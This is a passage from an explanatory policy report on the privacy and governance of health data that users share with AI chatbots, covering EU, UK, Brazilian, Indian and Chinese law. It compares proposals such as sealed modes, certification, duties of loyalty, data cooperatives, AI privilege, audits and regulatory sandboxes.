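- A later deadline of August 2028 covers high-risk AI in regulated products, the group that includes medical devices.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated this October, also gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only postponed the problem. Because of the delay, a medical assistant could reach the European market before these safeguards apply, although medical device law and the GDPR would already cover it.

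The GDPR has not changed yet. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed amending it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One amendment would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company that couldn't reasonably identify the people concerned. A collection of food diaries without names might then have fallen outside the GDPR for one company but not for another. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, objected that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

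The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its position on 21 October. According to White, it kept the existing definition but supported allowing some use of sensitive data in AI training, with safeguards. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection", 2026) criticises the position for opening personal data to training.

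The Commission's version of the training exception was meant for sensitive data that remain in a training set after a company has tried to keep them out. It would not clearly allow a company to deliberately train on Dana's health conversations. But health details also appear in ordinary chats about recipes and travel, so the exception's effect depends largely on how hard a company must look for them.

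The Commission's proposal would also let companies refuse access requests they consider abusive because the person wants the data for a purpose other than data protection. This could affect independent research such as Dash and colleagues' study. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, lists an article from 17 November about similar concerns for workers. The article still describes the GDPR changes as planned.

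Negotiations on the final text can start only once Parliament has agreed its own position. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 amendments, so the final rules could differ considerably from both versions.

### The United Kingdom, Brazil, India and China

Three of these four countries give health data extra protection in their main privacy laws. India's new law does not.

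| Country | Extra protection for health data? | What this means for a dietary profile |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes. The UK kept the GDPR's ban on processing special-category data after Brexit. | Religion is also covered. The regulator's guidance treats an inference as sensitive if a company can draw it with reasonable certainty, or draws it in order to treat someone differently. |
| Brazil | Yes. The 2018 data protection law requires specific, prominent consent or another listed reason. | Religion is also covered. Health insurers may not use health data to select customers by risk. |
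| India | Not under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, which has no sensitive category. | A diagnosis and a shoe size follow the same basic rules. |
| China | Yes. The 2021 personal information law requires a specific purpose, real necessity and separate consent. | Religious belief is also covered, as is all personal information about children under 14. |

UK law is less strict than EU law about inferences. Panopticon's *Lawful processing conditions and special category data in the CJEU* notes that the Lithuanian ruling came after Brexit, so British courts may consider it but don't have to follow it. A calorie log that only suggests an illness is therefore less likely to count as health data in the UK than in the EU.

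India's 2011 rules treat medical records and health conditions as sensitive, but they will lapse when the main part of the 2023 act takes effect, which the government scheduled for May 2027. The new act does not give health data this status, though it still requires consent for most commercial uses and gives people rights to correct and erase their data. Once it fully applies, a user who tells ChatGPT about a kidney diet will have disclosed legally sensitive data under Brazilian law but not under Indian law.

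## Which governance approaches have been proposed, and how do they compare?

Even in Germany, where the law would cover her whole profile, Dana couldn't see whether a company deletes her old blood tests on time or who reads her messages. Lawyers, doctors and companies have proposed remedies that range from a redesigned chatbot to a new rule of evidence. A useful comparison covers who would have to do what, who would check, which risks would shrink or remain, and whether anyone has tried the remedy, since most are untested.

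### Sealed mode

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) proposes that chatbot companies offer a "sealed mode", a clearly marked place for sensitive conversations. Christakis proposes this because he found a gap between what users expect and what five general chatbots did in February 2026. Google could keep a Gemini conversation that a human reviewer had read for up to three years, even if the user deleted it. Anthropic could keep conversations flagged by its safety software for up to two years, and the software's scores for up to seven years. With at least two of the companies, a user who had opted out of training could undo that choice for a whole conversation by clicking thumbs up or down on one reply.

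Sealed mode, a six-part proposal, would use the product's design to limit what the company can do, so that users rely less on its promises.

| Part | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|
| No training | Keep sealed conversations out of training and product improvement, apart from narrow safety exceptions |
| No advertising | Show no adverts there, and never use the content to choose adverts elsewhere |
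| Separate personalisation | Use a health profile only inside sealed mode, with the user's permission, and let the user view and delete it |
| Strict retention | Delete conversations quickly by default, with only short security logs |
| Little human review | Stop random quality checks, let staff read conversations only under set criteria, and log each access |
| Cryptographic protection | Encrypt stored conversations and, where feasible, process them so that staff can't read them |

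Sealed mode allows some memory, unlike the temporary chats that many chatbots already offer. With Dana's permission, the assistant could store her age range, diabetes diagnosis, metformin use and nut allergy for later health questions.

But the assistant could not use that profile anywhere else, so it might suggest walnuts if Dana asked for a recipe in an ordinary chat. OpenAI's early users had most of their health conversations outside a similar space, so many people would probably not use a sealed mode.

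Christakis expects a different objection, that people would use sealed mode to hide abuse. He would have it refuse requests outside health and wellbeing, and keep automated checks for emergencies such as a threat of self-harm. Staff could read a conversation in exceptional cases. These limits seem sensible, but they make it more important to classify each question correctly. A filter that didn't recognise a question about supper as a health question might turn Dana away.

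Christakis does not settle who would check whether a company meets the standard. A company could declare that it does, which is fast but hard to verify. An industry standard would make audits easier but take years to write, and a regulator's seal would be more credible but might not keep up with the products. Christakis also accepts that some of his recommendations may raise costs, slow replies or remove features, and wants companies to state these trade-offs openly.

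### How five health products measured up

Christakis then compared the health assistants launched in early 2026 with his six parts, using what the companies had published by 22 March.

| Part | ChatGPT Health | Claude | Copilot Health | Amazon Health AI | Perplexity Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | Promised | Promised | Promised | Trains on "abstracted patterns" | Promised |
| No advertising | Promised for health | No adverts in Claude at all | Not addressed | No marketing use of protected health information, but may recommend Amazon's health products | Not addressed |
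| Separate personalisation | Yes | Not documented | Data kept apart; memory not documented | Unclear | Yes |
| Strict retention | No period given | No period given | No period given | No period given | Partly: raw data fetched on demand and not stored permanently |
| Little human review | Limited authorised staff, for safety | Not specified | Not specified | Strict access controls mentioned | Not specified |
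| Company unable to read the content | No | No | No | No | No |

None of the five products met the full standard. Christakis considered ChatGPT Health the closest, but OpenAI could still read its conversations. In his summary, he credits all five products with keeping health data separate, but in his table he documents separate health memories for only two.

A missing entry means that a company had published no rule, though it may have had one. Dana still can't rely on a deletion period that nobody has told her about.

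The table is also out of date because it predates the July redesign described in eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* (2026). OpenAI dropped separate health memories in that redesign, so ChatGPT Health, which came closest to sealed mode in March, has moved away from it on one of the six parts. Anthropic moved toward sealed mode in August by making health memories in Claude opt-in.

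### A chatbot its owner can't read

A general chatbot now has the part that all five products lacked. On 13 May 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, a private way to use its Meta AI chatbot in WhatsApp and in a separate app. Meta runs the model on the kind of sealed servers described earlier, and an outside company relays each message so that Meta doesn't learn who sent it. The conversation disappears when the user leaves it.

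In *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, Christakis and Swire (2026) call this the first real deployment of something like sealed mode. Meta can't train on the chats because it can't read them, and its staff can review a message only if the user reports it. Meta's documents didn't mention advertising, so Christakis and Swire inferred from the design that Meta can't use these chats to choose adverts.

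Meta's approach gives up personalisation altogether. A user with a nut allergy would have to mention it every time she asked for a recipe, and she couldn't send a photograph of her fridge because the feature handles only text. Christakis and Swire acknowledge that these limits make the product noticeably worse to use. Nobody has yet shown at this scale that a chatbot can remember a user's allergies without the company that runs it being able to read them.

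Two security firms examined the system underlying Incognito Chat. Trail of Bits found 28 problems, and Meta fixed the eight serious ones before release. NCC Group spent 115 person-days reviewing an earlier feature that summarises messages. It confirmed from the source code that the system doesn't keep the data, but warned that users' anonymity depends on Meta and the relay company not working together. Both reviews came out before Meta announced the chatbot, so they are better evidence for the system than for the chatbot itself.

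### Certification by what an assistant does

Sealed mode protects Dana's conversation but doesn't make the advice safer. Liu and Liu try to address both problems with certification. An assistant that advises on medicines or interprets symptoms would have to meet the requirements for those functions, even if its maker sold it as a wellness coach. The requirements would get stricter as the health problem became more severe and urgent, harm became harder to reverse, the advice became easier to act on, and the number of users grew.

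Accredited auditors, or bodies authorised by a regulator, would check how a company handles data and crises, whether its advice is fair to different groups, and whether it describes the product honestly. App stores, insurers and hospitals could then refuse uncertified products.

A major change might require a new assessment. Liu and Liu's examples of major changes include redesigned interfaces and new links to data, so ChatGPT's July redesign would probably have qualified. At the time, OpenAI could make the change without asking anyone outside the company.

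Each company would be responsible for what it controls. The developer of the underlying model would be responsible for its basic safety and documentation, and the company that runs the assistant for the interface and the protection of users. OpenAI does both, but a start-up that builds a food diary on another company's model would share responsibility with that model's developer. Companies offering these assistants directly to the public would owe users a higher duty of care. Those that passed independent checks could get limited protection from lawsuits, provided that injured users had another way to claim compensation.

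Liu and Liu also want users, carers and clinicians to have a standard way to report harm, including dangerous advice and privacy breaches. Today, if Dana's assistant told a caterer about her metformin, the mistake would probably not be recorded in any statistics. Liu and Liu illustrate their proposal with an invented mental health assistant for people aged 13 to 25. After a critical event, its operator would suspend the faulty feature within 24 hours if technically feasible, and notify the regulator within 72 hours where the law requires it. An independent safety board would investigate the cause.

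The paper labels many of its proposals by the kind of support they have, though not all of them.

| Label | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence-informed | Findings from health assistants or similar tools support the proposal | Active safeguards against mishandled crises, dangerous medicine advice and invented medical claims |
| Normative | The proposal expresses an ethical commitment and doesn't rest mainly on data | The elevated duty of care; independent oversight funded by industry levies or public money |
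| Conceptual | Nobody has yet tested the design's effects in real use | Enforcing certification through app stores and insurers; suspending features after a serious event |

Even the first label needs some caution, because the findings mostly show that a problem exists. For example, Liu and Liu cite a 2025 evaluation in which 1.47% of AI-written clinical summaries contained invented statements and 3.45% left out something clinically important. These error rates are a reason to want safeguards, but they don't show that certification would reduce the errors, and writing summaries is a different task from answering Dana's questions.

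Nobody has reliable figures for what certification would cost. Liu and Liu expect basic measures, such as stating what the assistant is for and accepting reports of harm, to be fairly cheap. Independent audits and continuous monitoring would be a moderate to high recurring expense. OpenAI could afford that more easily than a start-up or a hospital, so strict rules might leave the market to the companies that already hold the most health data. Liu and Liu suggest shared testing facilities, mutual recognition of audits and lighter requirements for small developers.

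The proposal could also disadvantage people with poor access to care. An assistant would refer requests for an individual diagnosis or treatment to a professional. In one example, it gives general lifestyle advice but declines to interpret the user's attached laboratory results. Dana can take her HbA1c result to her doctor, but someone who uses a chatbot because they can't afford a doctor might get no explanation.

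### When the advice reaches a doctor

Suppose Dana brings her doctor a summary in which her assistant concludes that her blood sugar control has worsened and suggests a higher dose of metformin. The doctor didn't ask for this advice and can't inspect the system that produced it. Xie and colleagues, two of whom wrote the certification proposal, describe a three-layer scheme for such visits.

The evidence and provenance layer would have the developer state which model wrote the summary, which data it used, what dates the data cover, and which statements are measurements rather than inferences. The developer would also state how the company uses and keeps the data. If these details are missing, the doctor would treat the summary like anything else a patient mentions and check it against the medical record. The doctor might then find that the assistant had relied on an HbA1c result from the spring.

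Under clinical arbitration, the clinic would sort advice by risk. A tip about vegetables would need only ordinary conversation. For the metformin dose, the doctor would record the assistant's recommendation, why they accepted or rejected it, and what they and Dana decided. Signs of an emergency would immediately trigger the clinic's urgent procedures.

Under the competence and accountability layer, developers are responsible for the product and its privacy practices, clinics for their procedures, and doctors for reasonable checks on advice that could affect treatment. Doctors would not be responsible for flaws inside the model.

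The scheme does little for privacy beyond providing a better record of where the data came from. It doesn't limit what the assistant's company can do with Dana's profile, and it may create another copy. The sample intake form invites patients to upload a screenshot, which could put her religious fasts or grocery budget into her hospital record. HIPAA would protect that copy, but a clinic could keep those details out of the record by asking only for the relevant recommendation.

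Xie and colleagues also worry that patients who arrive with detailed summaries will get more of the doctor's attention than those who can't afford a watch or a subscription. They want clinics to set priorities by medical need and offer standard forms, interpreters and help from staff. They state that the scheme has not been validated, and they expect many companies to disclose too little for the provenance layer to work fully in the near term.

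### Voluntary codes

Companies can sign a code of conduct much faster than a legislature can pass a law. The CARIN Alliance, an American group that includes insurers, healthcare providers, technology companies and patient advocates, published one in 2018 for apps that handle health data outside HIPAA. Companies that adopt it commit to explaining how they use data, obtaining consent and keeping it secure. They mostly vouch for their own compliance, although an accreditation programme offers an outside check.

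The code would address several of Dana's concerns, especially those about the intermediaries that fetch her records, but a company that plans to sell her data can decline to sign it.

In July 2025 the US government announced a broader health technology pledge by more than 60 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google and OpenAI. They promised to make records easier to share and to develop tools for patients, such as conversational assistants and apps for managing diabetes and obesity. The pledge may help Dana collect her records in one place, but it is much less useful for controlling what a company does with them afterwards, since its main purpose is to promote data sharing.

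The Future of Privacy Forum notes that regulators may enforce a company's public statements about extra protection for health data, as the FTC did when GoodRx broke its promises. Regulators may therefore be able to hold a company to a voluntary code it has signed. The Forum also says that how to measure whether voluntary safeguards work is unresolved.

A company can also replace a promise with a weaker one, as OpenAI did when it stopped keeping health memories separate. Any users who had chosen the product for that protection had no say in the change.

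### A duty of loyalty

The American law professor Jack Balkin has argued that companies holding sensitive personal data should be treated as "information fiduciaries". They would owe their users duties similar to those of a doctor, who must put a patient's interests before the hospital's income when recommending an operation. Law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have developed a related duty of loyalty, which would bar a company from using people's data or designing its products in ways that conflict with users' best interests.

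A duty of loyalty would cover some practices that ordinary privacy rules handle badly. If Amazon's assistant sent Dana to a One Medical clinician when a pharmacist's advice would have been enough, she might have a complaint even though she had agreed to every data use. The duty would also apply to practices that legislators had not anticipated. Courts or regulators would decide whether the company had been disloyal, usually after the harm had occurred.

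Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised Balkin's idea in 2019. They argued that a company that earns its money from advertising has a permanent conflict with its users, and that its directors also owe duties to shareholders. Directors must obey the law even when it lowers profits, which answers the point about shareholders. But a company that depends on targeted adverts might still have to change its business to be loyal to its users, or judges might interpret loyalty so loosely that it need not.

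The wording is also vague, which makes compliance harder for small developers without a legal department. An assistant that encourages Dana to log every meal may be helping with her diabetes, increasing the time she spends in the app, or both. In 2018, Senator Brian Schatz introduced a federal bill with duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality, but Congress has not passed it. Long experience with doctors and lawyers shows that such duties can work for individual professionals, but it is little evidence of how they would work for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

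### Data trusts and cooperatives

Dana can't negotiate with OpenAI alone, but a million patients acting together might be able to. In a data trust, people hand certain rights over their data to a trustee, who must use them for the members' benefit. In a data cooperative, the members own the organisation and vote on its rules. Either could refuse to share food diaries with an assistant whose maker wouldn't rule out advertising.

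MIDATA, a Swiss non-profit cooperative founded in 2015, already does something similar for research. Members store health data in their accounts and choose which studies may use it. EU law also recognises data cooperatives and sets rules for data intermediaries, including limits on using the data for their own purposes.

The operator of a broker such as AskWearables has to hold the complete record. A cooperative could solve one problem with this arrangement, because an operator controlled by its members would have less reason to exploit them. The cooperative would keep the diary and send the assistant only "no nuts, moderate carbohydrate".

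The difficulty for a data cooperative is getting large companies to take part. The companies behind the assistants launched in 2026 use commercial intermediaries and have little reason to accept a cooperative's terms until it has many members, but few people will join until it works with the assistants they use. A cooperative also needs money for security, and thieves could steal its records too. The members with the time and confidence to vote on data policy may not be typical of the patients whose data it holds. MIDATA is evidence that the model can serve research projects, but not that it can govern an assistant people use every day.

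### Legal privilege for conversations with AI

None of these arrangements would necessarily stop a court from ordering a company to hand over Dana's conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for an "AI privilege" that would let people keep their chats out of court, much as they can with what they tell a therapist.

In *Against an AI Privilege*, Robbins (2025) considers the best argument for a legal privilege for conversations with chatbots, which is that people might speak more openly, including those whom shame, stigma or cost keeps away from a professional. He rejects it because existing privileges depend on professional duties, confidentiality and accountability, which chatbots lack. He also thinks a privilege would deprive courts of evidence and make AI companies harder to scrutinise.

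Giving the privilege to the user would partly answer the concern about scrutiny. Dana could waive it and use her chats to show that an assistant had given her dangerous advice. But a lawyer looking for the same advice in thousands of other people's chats would have a harder time.

The scope of an AI privilege would be difficult to define. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege*, lawmakers would need rules for stored memories and for chats with several purposes, such as one about both a recipe and a divorce. People might also route ordinary business documents through a chatbot to hide them. And it would be odd to keep a conversation from a judge while letting the AI company use it for training or advertising.

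Existing rulings on whether conversations with AI are protected concern legal advice, not health. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), investigators searching a defendant's computer found conversations with Claude about legal questions. Judge Jed Rakoff refused to protect them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era*, because Claude isn't a lawyer and the defendant had consulted it without a lawyer's instruction. The chats also weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to others. In two other cases, courts protected material that people representing themselves had prepared with AI. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* describes legal commentary on such exchanges as split.

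A privilege for health chats would give them more protection than the law gives many conversations with doctors. American federal courts recognise a privilege for psychotherapy but generally not for ordinary medical care, so Dana's questions about metformin could be better protected if she asked a chatbot than if she asked her doctor.

Technology may protect Dana sooner. Christakis (2026), in the second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, argues that courts and police can't easily obtain a conversation from a company that is unable to read it. Making chats unreadable to the company would also weaken the point about confidentiality in *Heppner*, since the company could no longer train on them. It would not protect a copy on Dana's own phone.

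### Audits and supervised trials

Most of these proposals depend on someone outside the company checking its work, which Christakis found lacking for all five health products. Microsoft cited the international standard ISO 42001 for Copilot Health, but that standard concerns how an organisation manages its AI systems, so Dana can't learn from it how long Microsoft keeps her conversations.

A more useful audit would test whether a company keeps its promises. The auditor could create an account for an invented patient, delete it, and look for remaining copies of the data. The auditor could also enter a fictional diagnosis and check whether related adverts appear. The reviews of WhatsApp's system are the best evidence here that audits can help, since they led Meta to fix serious flaws before release. But a company usually pays its own auditor and chooses what the auditor sees, and the result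 may no longer apply after the next update. Liu and Liu suggest funding oversight through regulatory fees or an industry-wide levy, which would make reviewers less dependent on any one company.

Christakis recommends regulatory sandboxes for Europe. In a sandbox, a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision. The AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one or take part in a joint one. The company and the regulator agree on a plan, and the regulator can stop the test if it reveals serious risks that the company can't reduce. A company that follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines but remains liable for harm to others. Small companies can generally take part for free.

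A sandbox would not exempt anyone from the GDPR, so the company would still need Dana's explicit consent or another exception. But the sandbox would let a regulator observe how many users understand the consent screen, or how often the assistant uses facts it doesn't need, before millions of people connect their records.

The closest precedent is in British finance, where economists found that start-ups entering the regulator's sandbox went on to raise about 15% more capital. That is encouraging for small developers, but it isn't evidence that customers were safer. Sandbox trials are also voluntary and temporary, and a company's behaviour under supervision may not predict how it behaves two years later.

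### The proposals side by side

Some of the proposals conflict. A company that can't read conversations can't search them for dangerous advice, so the monitoring that Liu and Liu propose becomes harder. In WhatsApp's system, automated checks still run inside the sealed server and users can report a message. These measures help with obvious emergencies, but someone who doesn't realise that a diet plan is dangerous won't report it.

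Other proposals depend on each other. Without an audit, users have to take the company's word that a sealed mode is private, and an audit can test little unless the company has made specific commitments. The last column of the table covers evidence that each proposal works, which is much scarcer than evidence of the problems the proposals are meant to solve.

| Proposal | Who must do what | Who checks | Main risk it reduces | What it leaves | Evidence that it works |
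|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed mode | Chatbot companies build a protected space for sensitive conversations | Undecided: the company, a standards body or a regulator | Reuse of conversations and access by staff | Health questions asked elsewhere; less useful personalisation | Incognito Chat shows that a version without memory is feasible |
| Certification, shared accountability and harm reporting | Developers and operators meet requirements set by what the assistant does | Accredited auditors and regulators | Unsafe advice and poor data handling behind a "wellness" label | High costs for small developers; fewer answers for people without a doctor | Untested as a system |
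| Three-layer clinical scheme | Developers disclose sources; clinics and doctors assess the advice | Clinics | Treatment based on wrong or outdated AI summaries | The company's own use of the profile; an extra copy in the medical record | Not validated |
| Voluntary codes | Companies make public promises | Mostly the companies; the FTC if they break a promise | Undisclosed sharing | Companies that don't sign, or that change their terms | Past FTC cases show that promises can be enforceable |
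| Duty of loyalty | Companies avoid using data against users' interests | Courts and regulators | Manipulative referrals and adverts | Vague limits; breaches by outsiders | Long use among professionals, little for large platforms |
| Data trusts and cooperatives | Trustees or members decide who may use the data | Members, trustees and, in the EU, regulators | Individuals' weak bargaining position | Theft; assistants that refuse the terms | Small research projects such as MIDATA |
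| Legal privilege | Courts refuse to admit or order the release of certain chats | Judges | Use of chats in lawsuits and prosecutions | Training, advertising and breaches | No general privilege exists; rulings on legal chats differ |
| Independent audits | Companies open their systems to outside experts | Auditors | False claims and undetected flaws | Later changes; auditors who depend on the company's fees | Reviews of WhatsApp's system found serious flaws, which Meta fixed |
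| Supervised trials in the EU | Companies test products under an agreed plan | National regulators | Large-scale release of an untested product | What happens after the trial | Start-ups in British finance gained funding; effects on users' safety unknown |
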